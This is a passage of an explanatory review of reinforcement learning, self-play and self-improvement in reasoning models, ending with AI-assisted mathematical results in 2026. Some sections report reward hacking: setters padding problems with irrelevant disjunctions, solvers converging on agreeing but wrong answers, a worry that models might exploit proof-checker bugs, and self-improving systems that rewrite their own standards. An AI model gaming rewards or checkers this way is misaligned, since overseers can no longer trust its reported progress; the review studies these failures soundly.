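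The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, but the hybrid's pass@1 was 18.4%, which is 90.5% of the gain from training. In a larger run with hundreds of attempts per problem, the scores were:

| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The base and trained models again scored about the same at 256 attempts. The hybrid scored higher than both, although its lead over the base model could be due to chance. Its lead over the trained model was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 11 percentage points.

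That 4% comes to about 250 tokens in a typical answer, and each one influences what the base model writes next. The hybrid's answers were nearly twice as long as the base model's. Many of the borrowed tokens look trivial. The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and just making the base model start with that word raised pass@1 to 13.2%. In a sample of successful answers, about three quarters of the changes were ordinary differences in wording.

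Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, at places where the trained model often used it, lowered pass@1 to 4.5%. Using the base model's most likely token where the two models disagreed, after the same opening word, gave 14.7%. The trained model had apparently learned when to stop and check, and which continuation to choose in a given context.

These results fit poorly with a simple version of the sharpening theory. Zhang and colleagues tried to sharpen the base model directly, using a sampling method that favours answers whose full text the model gives a high probability. This helped a little on easier problems but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The method also left more answers unfinished or stuck in repetition, so a better sampling method might help more.

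Zhang and colleagues argue that a trained model's own pass@256 can understate what it has learned, because its decisions solved more problems when the base model wrote the rest of the answer. The experiment does not show that the base model could have solved the problems by itself, because the hybrid had the trained model's help at every step. Nor does it show, as they acknowledge, that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

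### Why answers become less varied

The hybrid may have done better because it kept more of the base model's variety. Among 16 answers to the same problem, the base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, the hybrid 9.7 and the trained model only 3.2. The number of different final answers fell less, from 9.4 for the base model to 8.0 for the trained one. Zhang and colleagues did not test separately whether lost variety caused the difference in pass@256, and they do not claim that it did.

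GRPO can reduce variety even when all the methods a model uses are valid. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30% of the time and by an unusual one 1% of the time. A group of 16 answers will probably contain several uses of the common method and none of the unusual one. Training then makes the common method more likely, and since probabilities must add up to 100%, the unusual one usually becomes less likely. This resembles the loss of rare categories in model collapse, except that the checker also removes wrong answers, so pass@1 can rise while variety falls.

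Raising the sampling temperature only partly undoes the loss. Yue and colleagues raised it until a trained model's output was as varied as the base model's, measured by the uncertainty of each token. The trained model's pass@*k* improved slightly but remained below the base model's at large *k*. Training with 32 answers per question instead of 8 also helped a little.

### Evidence for new abilities

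A model can gain the ability to solve a long problem by becoming more reliable at each step. If it gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes all five in 0.24% of attempts (0.3⁵). If training raises its success rate on each step to 70%, it completes all five in 17% of attempts (0.7⁵), about seventy times as often.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with invented symbolic systems that could not have appeared in the models' pretraining data. One system combines cipher-machine settings by adding their letters, counting A as 0, B as 1 and so on, and returning to A after Z, so A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 12,800 single operations for 100 steps. They then tested the models on 800 problems that required two to five operations in a row. No multi-step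 problems had appeared in training.

The original models failed many of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, models solved 22.6% of these problems at least once in eight attempts, and their average success rate on the ones they solved was about 60%. The correlation between the success rate on a whole problem and the product of the success rates on its steps ranged from 0.69 to 0.96. But the Llama and Gemma models got worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

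Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, but a model that fails 128 times may still be able to succeed. A model with a true success rate of 2% would have about an 8% chance of failing all 128 attempts. In the five-step example, the untrained model would have a 91% chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts. The experiment gives a convincing account of how small improvements add up to a large one, but it does not show that the models learned a new kind of step.

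Cai and colleagues tried to teach models to solve problems they previously could not. In each of three rounds, they gave a model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. They then fine-tuned the model on a teacher model's solutions to 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what it could solve. Finally, they ran GRPO on a range of problems chosen to include some that were hard but solvable.

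They did this with five models and tested them on two years of AIME problems and MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems. Before training, the models failed all 256 attempts on 538 problems in total, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After training, they solved 226 of these but failed all 256 attempts on 38 others that they had solved before, so the total fell to 350. Pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas ordinary GRPO lowered it by 0.5.

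The method is partly distillation, since the teacher supplied up to 60 worked solutions per model. The main comparison doesn't include a model given only those solutions, so it can't separate their effect from reinforcement learning's. Some starting scores are also suspiciously low. Cai and colleagues report a pass@1 of 0% on AIME for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, while Zhang and colleagues measured about 20% for the base version of a model of that size from the same family. If the test cut answers short or failed to recognise their format, part of the gain may come from learning to finish before the cutoff or use the expected format.

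Longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning may also expand the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and others, 2025) for this view.

### How much "new" depends on the number of tries

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from models with no more than 32 billion parameters. Where the papers report the length of training runs, it ranges from 100 to 832 steps, compared with 10,400 for the far larger DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The results support the view that short runs mostly help models produce solutions they could already find more reliably. They are weak evidence about training at leading laboratories, which may use far more compute, a wider range of problems and tools that give the model feedback as it works. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training, better exploration and repeated interaction with an environment might overcome the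 limit they found.

Pass@*k* also becomes less informative as *k* grows. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a pass@1000 of 63%. A base model that guesses among a few plausible numbers would do even better. Proofs and programs are much harder to guess, but any model that gives every token some probability will write any given proof if it has enough attempts. With unlimited attempts, no training could count as adding an ability by this measure.

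A solution that takes a million attempts to find is not available in practice. At 5,000 tokens per attempt, a million attempts use 5 billion tokens, and the user still needs a way to recognise the one that works. Training that raises the success rate from one in a million to one in two gives the model an ability that the base model did not have in any useful sense. It also lets the model use the solution as a step in a longer problem, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

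A trained model could go beyond human knowledge even if it never went beyond what its base model could produce. A base model can write sentences, programs and proofs that nobody has written before, and a few of them may be correct. Training can use a checker to find those few and make them more likely, even if nobody knew them beforehand. The limit that Yue and colleagues describe depends on what a model can produce in a feasible number of attempts, which may be more or less than what people know. Their tests cannot show which, because they used problems that people had already solved.

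## Can a model keep improving on problems it sets itself?

A model learns little from reinforcement learning on problems it always solves or never solves, so it needs a steady supply of harder problems as it improves. In Go, self-play supplied them automatically. The nearest equivalent for a language model is to have a second model, or the same model in a second role, write problems for it to solve.

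### From borrowed problems to invented ones

Researchers removed people from the training loop in stages. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner, 2022), people still supplied the problems and answers, and the model wrote only the reasoning. When it got a problem wrong, the researchers showed it the right answer and asked for reasoning that led there. They fine-tuned the model on the reasoning that ended in right answers, then repeated the process. The method needed a model that could already solve some of the problems, and it failed with OpenAI's GPT-2 even on arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions were also a problem, because bad reasoning often reaches the right answer by luck.

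In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, instead of a human, grade its answers, and then trained it on those grades. They argue that a fixed grader trained on human preferences could limit a model to human-level performance. After three rounds, their model beat several commercial systems, including a 2023 version of GPT-4, on a leaderboard judged by another model, and it also got better at grading. Three rounds are too few to tell whether such gains continue.

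Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), also from 2024, trains a model to favour human-written answers over those its previous version gave. Once the two are indistinguishable, the model has nothing left to learn, so it cannot improve beyond the human answers. More recent systems, such as *J-Zero* (2026), start without any human-written problems or answers.

### One model as setter and solver

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a single model write programming tasks and solve them. Each task consists of a program, an input and the resulting output, with one of the three hidden for the model to work out. For example, given a program that doubles a number and adds 1, and the input 3, the model would have to find the output, 7.

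- In deduction, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output, 7.
- In abduction, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that works.
- In induction, it sees a short description and some pairs, such as 3 and 7 or 5 and 11, and has to write a program that also works on hidden pairs.

The model doesn't need to work out the answers to the problems it sets, because Python runs each program and computes the output. It can therefore set problems that it can't yet solve reliably. Python also filters out programs that crash, use certain risky modules or give different outputs on two runs.

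The solver earns a reward for each right answer. The setter's reward is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, but the setter gets nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. The setter therefore earns 0.875 for a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and 0.125 for one that it gets right seven times.

Training started from one program, which returns its input, and raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 coding model's average score on programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. Its average mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code. Larger versions gained more, from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 with 14 billion. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model gained only 3.2 points, and occasionally wrote chains of thought that the researchers found concerning.

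The coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-written problems, which used 57,000 of them and started from the general version of Qwen2.5. But when *Absolute Zero* started from that version too, its average works out at about 46.8, against 48.6 for the model trained on human problems. The self-set problems were therefore nearly as useful as human ones. "Zero data" refers only to the problems, since Qwen2.5 had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

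Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, did without Python as well. They trained two models, a Challenger that sets tasks and a Solver that learns from them. The Challenger was rewarded most for tasks at the edge of the Solver's ability, and the Solver's most common answer to each question was treated as correct. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model gained 6.49 points on mathematics and 7.54 on general reasoning. An 8-billion-parameter version gained 3.81 points on the general tests after three rounds, according to the *R-Zero* project page. Sick, Hoyer and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Training*, later tried their own version of R-Zero on two of Google's small Gemma 4 models and measured average gains of only 0.9 to 3.5 points. Their models had already been fine-tuned, which may have left less room for improvement.

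### Why the setter drifts

A reward of 1 − *s* rewards the setter for hard problems, whether or not they are useful. The setter can increase its reward by adding irrelevant conditions to an easy problem until the solver starts making mistakes.

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, analyse how far such a loop can get in mathematics. They picture all theorems as points in a network and link two theorems if any prover of a given kind would succeed on them about equally often. The setter moves from theorems the prover can handle to their neighbours. Chen and Li prove that the number of provable theorems grows exponentially if, for every finite set *A* of theorems,

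κ × (links leading out of *A*) ≥ (link ends in *A*),

where κ is a constant. The condition means that a fixed share of any set's links leads somewhere new. It fails if the theorems form a single chain, because a run of 1,000 neighbouring theorems then has at most two links leading out.

Chen and Li assume this condition rather than showing that mathematics meets it. They also note that exponential growth could consist entirely of ever longer arithmetic problems. Two earlier systems had this problem. The setter in Minimo, which learned mathematics from axioms alone, made its statements longer instead of deeper, and STP, which proves theorems in Lean, needed a filter to remove inelegant statements. Chen and Li therefore propose rewarding diversity, measured by how many further theorems lie within a few steps of those the prover already knows.

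### Adding a guide

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, ran a loop of this kind for much longer than earlier studies had. They chose 3,323 mathematics problems written in Lean, from school to undergraduate level, and left out those that existing provers solved easily. The goal was to solve as many as possible. Three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, which DeepSeek had trained to write Lean proofs, took on different roles:

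1. The Conjecturer reads a target problem that nobody in the loop has solved yet and writes a simpler, related one.
2. The Solver makes eight attempts at each target and each new problem, and Lean checks the proofs.
3. The Guide grades each new problem for its relevance to the target and for its clarity.

The Solver trains on its correct proofs of problems that it solves no more than half the time. The Conjecturer's reward is the product of a difficulty score and the Guide's score. The difficulty score is 1 − *s*, or zero for problems that the Solver never solves and for the easiest 30% in each batch. The Guide's score is

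relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy),

where relevance runs from 0 to 5 and complexity from 0 to 4, and redundancy is 1 if the problem has unnecessary premises. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero.

Suppose the Solver proves a new statement once in eight attempts, and the Guide gives the statement 4 for relevance, 1 for complexity and 0 for redundancy. The reward is 7/8 × 6, or 5.25. A rambling statement with a complexity of 4 gets no reward, however hard it is to prove.

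After about 4 million attempts without the Guide, the Conjecturer began to write long conclusions that joined many alternatives with "or". Over 80% of its problems contained such disjunctions, compared with under 10% of the targets, and its conclusions became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets. In one case, given the same target about the sides of a triangle, the guided Conjecturer wrote a problem that assumed an order for the side lengths, which a proof by cases would need, while the unguided one wrote a convoluted list of alternatives. The unguided Conjecturer also produced more problems that the Solver could train on, but they didn't help with the targets.

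To compare the methods, Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets solved so far and estimated the ceiling it was approaching.

| Training method | Share of targets solved |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on the targets alone | Baseline |
| Conjecturer sees no target and has no Guide | No better than the baseline |
| Conjecturer sees a target but never learns | Better than the baseline, until the Solver masters its problems |
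| Conjecturer sees a target and learns without the Guide | Fitted ceiling of 65.5% |
| Full method with the Guide | Fitted ceiling of 67.1%, which is 7% above the baseline's |

Most of the improvement came from showing the Conjecturer an unsolved target. The Guide raised the estimated ceiling by 1.6 percentage points, which is not much more than the 1.1 points that the estimate typically varied when the researchers refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The Guide may matter more in longer runs, because the statements started to become complicated only late in training.

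"Self-guidance" also involved human taste. The researchers wrote the Guide's grading rules after a long trial run in which they read the generated problems and noted their flaws. Those rules penalise disjunctions directly, which partly explains the low share of disjunctions. Bailey and colleagues expect harder problems to require a Guide that learns which stepping stones are useful.

After 200 rounds, the 7-billion-parameter model had solved more of the targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved with four attempts at each. By then, the small model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem and had trained on its successes. This makes self-play an effective way to use computing power on a fixed list of problems, but it is not evidence that the small model had become the better prover in general.

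The hardest problems give more direct evidence on whether training can add new abilities. Plain reinforcement learning failed to solve 1,346 of the problems in 4 million attempts. The full method solved nearly 10% of these, though it had 8 million attempts. Some of the difference may come from the extra attempts, but the guided model made steady progress on these problems from early in the run.

The loop can also fail on the Solver's side. When Bailey and colleagues trained the Solver with CISPO, a method related to GRPO, its answers quickly lost their variety. The Solver then solved each problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than CISPO alone.

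### What enters the training pool

A model that sets problems in Lean can write useless ones but not ambiguous ones, because every Lean statement has a precise meaning. Problems that ask for the output of a Python program can lack a single right answer, because a program may print the items of a set in an order that changes from run to run.

In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether a good reward can make up for such tasks. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to set and solve problems about the output of programs, and separately varied the reward and the gate, which decides what enters the training pool. A strict gate admits a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver earned a reward either for matching the true output or for agreeing with its own other answers. The setter earned more for harder tasks, with difficulty measured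 against either the true output or the output the setter had claimed.

They repeated the experiment in a tiny language with 15 operations on whole numbers, where every valid expression has exactly one answer. The table shows accuracy after training.

| Gate | Solver's reward | Setter's reference | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 14% | 53% |
| Strict | True output | True output | 71% | 61% |
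| Strict | Agreement | True output | 67% | 63% |
| Strict | Agreement | Setter's claim | 67% | 60% |
| None | True output | True output | 0.2% | 50% |
| None | True output | Setter's claim | 0.6% | 58% |
| None | Agreement | True output | 0.2% | 38% |
| None | Agreement | Setter's claim | 0.7% | 18% |

With the strict gate, training worked under every reward tested. Without it, every reward failed in Python, including the one based on the true output, because the pool filled with programs that had no stable output to predict. Pu and colleagues conclude that the gate matters more than the reward. Results from the tiny language limit that conclusion. Without a gate, solvers rewarded for the true output stayed near their starting accuracy there, because the language itself ruled out ambiguous answers.

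The researchers then let a fraction of the failed programs through the gate, using agreement as the solver's reward. When they let 5% through, agreement during training had already begun to diverge from accuracy, but the test score hardly changed. At 20%, accuracy on the Python task was still 65%, but at 40% it was only 0.4%. An average that included other kinds of coding test was still slightly above its starting value at 40%, so a developer who watched only that average would have missed the collapse.

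This loop tolerated less contamination than ordinary training seems to. Pu and colleagues cite a study by Plesner and colleagues in which training on fixed problems kept most of its benefit even when up to 15% of the checker's labels were wrong. In self-play, bad tasks also affect what the setter writes next, so an error can grow from round to round.

Even with the strict gate, the model stopped improving after about step 440. It learned quickly for about the first 160 steps, while the setter was producing new problems, then more slowly from stored ones. By the time it stopped, fewer than 1% of the setter's proposals were entering the pool. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside. Bailey and colleagues' unsolved targets served a similar purpose by continuing to give the Conjecturer something new to aim at.

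### When agreement is the only reward

A model can be trained without an answer key by rewarding it for agreeing with itself. In Pu and colleagues' experiments, the solver answered each question 16 times, and the reward for each answer was the fraction of the 16 that matched it. If ten answers were "7", each of those earned 0.625. Training therefore makes the most common answer more common, which helps if that answer is usually right. With the strict gate, this raised accuracy in Python from 14% to 67%, almost as much as rewarding the true output did.

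Without the gate, the solver learned to earn the reward by making its answers agree, which was easier than getting them right. Within about 200 steps, its 16 answers to a question nearly always agreed and were nearly always wrong. GRPO learns only from differences between rewards, so once all the answers agree, it can't correct the errors. Ambiguous tasks worsened the problem because matching answers were easiest to produce on those.

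This collapse happened faster when the setter had access to the true outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that such a setter writes cleaner tasks, so the solver's answers converge more quickly. They also cite He and colleagues, who found that rewards of this kind work when a model's initial confidence correlates with correctness and fail otherwise.

Even the successful runs that used agreement as the reward had outside help, because Python ran every program before it entered the pool. The strict gate guaranteed that an answer existed without revealing it to the solver.

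Sick and colleagues use agreement as a filter instead of a reward. They give a model only the name of a topic, such as "Abstract Algebra", and it writes a question, some reasoning and an answer. They keep the question if the model reaches the same answer again, both from scratch and after rewording the question, unless it already gets that answer every time. They then give the reasoning and the answer to one copy of the model, the teacher, and only the question to another copy, the student. Training moves the student's probabilities for each next token closer to the teacher's.

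The smaller Gemma 4 model improved from 37.5% to 47.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, when answering without a chain of thought. Even when the researchers switched off the filters and made 75% of the generated answers wrong, the model scored 40.8% with this method, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same data lowered its score to 33.1%.

Before this training, the same model scored 69.9% when it could write a chain of thought, and training raised that score by only 1.2 points. Much of the larger gain probably came from the model learning to answer directly when it could already work out the answer at length. Sick and colleagues write that their method "can only amplify existing knowledge", and that mistakes the model makes consistently still pass the filter.

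### Starting from random weights

All of these language models learned from people before they began to set problems. Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed that stage in *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*. They started two small networks, a generator and a learner, from random weights, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo Zero's network. The generator writes programs for a universal machine, a very simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. Each program produces a string of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner is trained to predict the next byte.

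The researchers first considered rewarding the generator for strings that the learner found hard to predict. But a program can achieve this by emitting random bytes, which contain nothing to learn. The reward they chose instead is

*r* = |*g* · *P*(θ_half − θ_now)|.

Here θ_now is the learner's current weights and θ_half is its weights from halfway through its training so far. The gradient *g* shows how its loss on the program's output would change with each weight, and *P* rescales the weights as the training method does. The product estimates roughly how much the learner's loss on this output would change if it undid its recent learning. If the learner has already mastered the output, *g* is close to zero. If the output is noise, *g* should be mostly unrelated to the direction in which the learner has been moving. High rewards go to programs that extend something the learner has begun to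 learn. Cowsik and colleagues chose this formula after trying several others at small scale.

By round 512, the generator had found programs for Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences. None of these appeared among 164 million programs drawn at random. Data from later stages contained more learnable structure, and new learners trained on it predicted real text, audio and images better than those trained on data from earlier stages.

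The learner never trained on natural data, but its predictions of such data improved steadily as self-play used more computing power *C*. For each kind of data, the researchers fitted the curve

loss = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*b*),

where *E* is a floor that more computing power cannot lower. With *b* = 0.123, ten times the computing power removes about 25% of the loss above the floor.

| Data | *b* from self-play | Published *b* from natural data | Cut in loss above the floor from 10 times the compute of self-play |
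|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 0.123 | 0.048–0.099 | 25% |
| Small photographs | 0.145 | 0.065–0.10 | 28% |
| Speech (8-bit) | 0.260 | 0.12–0.14 | 45% |
| Human DNA | 0.435 | 0.01–0.06 | 63% |
| Program code in C | 0.116 | 0.17 | 23% |

A larger exponent means the model approaches its floor faster, which doesn't necessarily make its predictions better. Cowsik and colleagues expect a higher floor for self-play than for training on natural data. They divide what a model can learn into patterns common to many kinds of data, such as repetition and nesting, and facts about a particular world. Self-play can supply more and more of the patterns but none of the facts. A model might learn from it that an opening bracket usually has a closing one, but not which city is the capital of France. The data processing inequality sets this limit for any system without a source of information about the world.

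The exponents are also rough. The exponent for the same photographs fell from 0.145 to 0.066 when the researchers reordered the colour values. Natural data did influence the experiment, because the researchers chose settings such as the learning rate by testing on web text and DNA. The learner never trained on either, but its results on them are less independent than its other results.

Strings from hand-designed grammars, which imitate the nested structure of language, prepared a model better than self-play did for text and code, but worse for images, music and speech. Self-play also gave models a head start on ordinary training. A model that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens of environmental sound to finish training, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. That comparison leaves out the training done in self-play, and most of the difference in loss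 had disappeared by the end. All the models had fewer than 25 million parameters, so the experiment does not show whether the trend would continue at the size of current language models.

### When models work on their successors

In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that help improve themselves. They found that systems with stronger checkers tended to improve more. Proof checkers were the strongest, and models' assessments of themselves were the weakest. People still audited the results in nearly all the systems. The broadest example of self-improvement is AI research itself, in which models write the code, run the experiments and choose the ideas that go into the next model.

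Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes a progression from people writing all the code to agents that design and train their own successors. Chen and colleagues cite its statement that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code in May 2026, while choosing which problems to work on remained a bottleneck. They treat this account as context, not evidence, and note that outsiders know only what the leading laboratories publish about such work.

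Automating programming speeds up only part of a research project. Suppose a project takes four weeks of programming and six weeks of training runs and decisions. If AI reduces the programming time to nothing, the project still takes six weeks, so research goes at most 1.7 times as fast, however much code the model writes. The speed-up would be larger if models also chose better experiments and so needed fewer training runs.

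Chen and colleagues divide the choice of research direction into judging whether an idea has worked and deciding which ideas deserve a test. A strong checker makes the first problem easier, but no checker solves the second. In the self-play loops described above, people had largely decided what to test in advance by choosing the kind of task and the reward.

Few of the systems in the survey generate, check and apply their own improvements without human review. Chen and colleagues think the safety stakes are highest for systems that would also rewrite the standard they use to judge improvements. Such a system could drift as the unguided Conjecturer did, but there would be no fixed list of targets to show that it had stopped making progress.

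## Have AI systems found knowledge that no person had?

AI systems have found mathematical knowledge that no person had. In 2026, they settled problems that had been open for decades, including the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The answer is unusually clear in mathematics because a proof checker can establish that a result is right before anyone understands it. It is harder to say how much self-generated data contributed, since these systems had all learned from human mathematics first.

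### AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve

AlphaProof, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, applied AlphaZero's method to proofs in Lean. A language model translated about a million human-written problems into tens of millions of formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and trained on the proofs and disproofs that Lean accepted. For the hardest problems, it also generated many variants, such as special cases and generalisations, and trained on those until it could solve the original. It solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. People had already solved those problems, so AlphaProof had not yet found anything new.

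In 2025, DeepMind's AlphaEvolve found mathematical results that no person had found. In this system, a language model suggests changes to a program, an automatic scorer rates the results, and the best versions go into the model's next prompt. The model's weights never change, so it builds on its own output without training on it. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969. On 67 mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer 36 times and slightly improved on it 23 times, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

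Another DeepMind system, Aletheia, writes proofs in ordinary language. One part drafts a solution, another looks for errors and a third revises. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that checking a proof in a separate step let the model find flaws it had missed while writing, which fits the generation-verification gap described earlier. Aletheia worked through 700 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that a database listed as open. It solved four by itself, but most of its solutions were quite elementary. Another "open" problem was nearly identical to a question from a 2012 exam for Chinese high-school students. Some problems stay open only because few people have tried them, so the fame of a problem matters when judging what a solution shows.

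### Ten results from Astra

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. Many people had tried to settle the conjecture before an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample in May 2026. Quanta Magazine (2026) calls this the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model. Mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks.

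In August, OpenAI published ten more results, produced by an early version of its model Astra. One lowered the known upper limit on how densely equal spheres can fill a space of many dimensions, the first such improvement since 1978. Another concerned groups, which are collections of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can approximate any finite part of its multiplication table as closely as one likes. Mathematicians did not know whether every group was sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* (2026), Henry Yuen, a computer scientist who worked on another of the ten problems as a student, calls the new group simple and easy to describe.

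People turned Astra's arguments into papers with the model's help, and the model then translated each argument into Lean. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens for all ten solutions would have cost roughly $2,000. That figure leaves out failed attempts, and Harvey (2026), in *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, pointed out that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it tried. Harvey also reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said the public model Claude Fable had reproduced about half of the results within 24 hours, from a generic prompt and without internet access. If so, the ability to find those results was not unique to one company's training.

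### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers in 372 groups. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems. If each group answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of the problems. The low success rate does not make the solutions less new, but it limits what we can infer from them about whether the model will solve the next problem.

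The release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot had proposed in 2002. Imagine a map on which every town must get one of *k* colours. Each road has a rule that pairs every colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If some colouring obeys all the rules, it is easy to find, because the colour of one town determines its neighbours' colours, then their neighbours', and so on. If the best colouring breaks even 1% of the rules, this method can fail, since one broken rule passes a wrong colour along. Khot conjectured that for any small number ε, and enough colours, it is NP-hard to tell apart

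- maps on which some colouring obeys at least a share 1 − ε of the rules, and
- maps on which no colouring obeys more than a share ε.

NP-hard problems are at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. The conjecture implies limits for many other tasks. One such task is dividing a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. An algorithm from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8% of the maximum number of links, and the conjecture implies that guaranteeing a higher percentage is NP-hard.

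Human researchers were also making progress. Dor Minzer of MIT and two doctoral students had proved a weaker, related result after years of work. They rushed out a 95-page paper in September after hearing rumours of OpenAI's proof, according to *7年心血恐被AI抢先* (虎嗅网, 2026), a report on a Chinese news site. Given this progress, people might eventually have proved the full conjecture, though nobody had yet done so.

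The proof has a Lean certificate. Other papers in the release were published without one, and the next day OpenAI withdrew three because of sign errors and patched 14. OpenAI warns in its notes that some of the results without a Lean version "could have issues" (Fortnow, 2026, *OpenAI Math Collection*).

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A smooth formula estimates how many primes there are up to any number *x*, and its error grows roughly as *x*^θ. The Riemann zeta function equals zero at certain complex numbers, and θ is the upper limit of their real parts, excluding some well-understood zeros. If the hypothesis is true, these real parts are all exactly ½, so the error is about √*x* and the estimate gets roughly the first half of the digits right. Before October 2026 nobody had ruled out θ = 1, which would allow errors almost as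 large as *x*.

AI systems made progress on the Riemann hypothesis in stages. Anthropic reports that in August an unreleased version of Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have a real part of ½, up from a previously proven 41.6%. OpenAI's October release included a proof that θ, the least upper bound of the zeros' real parts, is less than 1, which is called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, made with Claude.

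Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge had guided the model for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Alpöge says he led Claude to combine two ideas that had worked together in a simpler setting, in a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In his words, Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is thus a joint discovery, and a weaker test of what a model can do alone than the October results.

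It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and no written paper. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day:

1. They used the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, which experts had vetted beforehand.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof.
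3. Two independent tools confirmed that the proved theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of those checkers come with a mathematical proof that they cannot accept a false proof. This precaution became more important during 2026, because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in proof checkers. Breitner (2026), who created one of the two, writes in *Riemann con leche* that some people worried a model might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. He has not seen a model try this unless someone asked it to.

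### What the results owe to human mathematics

The companies disclose little about how they trained these models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment as the research behind the released version, but gives no details of the training data. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results to "an internal frontier model". The researchers behind OpenAI's 2025 olympiad model, asked by Scientific American about training, described reinforcement learning in general terms and said that letting the model think for hours instead of minutes had brought surprising gains.

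Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the models set their own problems, whether Lean provided the rewards, or how much of the progress came from longer thinking. The results show what human text, reinforcement learning and a lot of computing power can achieve together, but not what self-generated data achieved by itself. No system that started from random weights, as AlphaZero did, has produced anything comparable in mathematics.

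Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs the database of Erdős problems, called Astra's ten results "big news" but rejected the idea that AI is replacing mathematicians. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI announces its "next major model Astra"*, he argued that mathematicians helped build the model, that it draws on more than a century of theory, and that its training included everything mathematicians have ever written.

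The results are still new, because a theorem that is absent from the literature cannot have been copied from it. Human mathematicians also learn from the literature. But Bloom's point suggests that the models could not have produced these results without people. Even the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis introduced no new concepts, according to the experts interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). One of them, Alexander Dunn, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas", and it relied partly on techniques that he had helped develop. A model trained on the whole literature may find connections that no single reader would.

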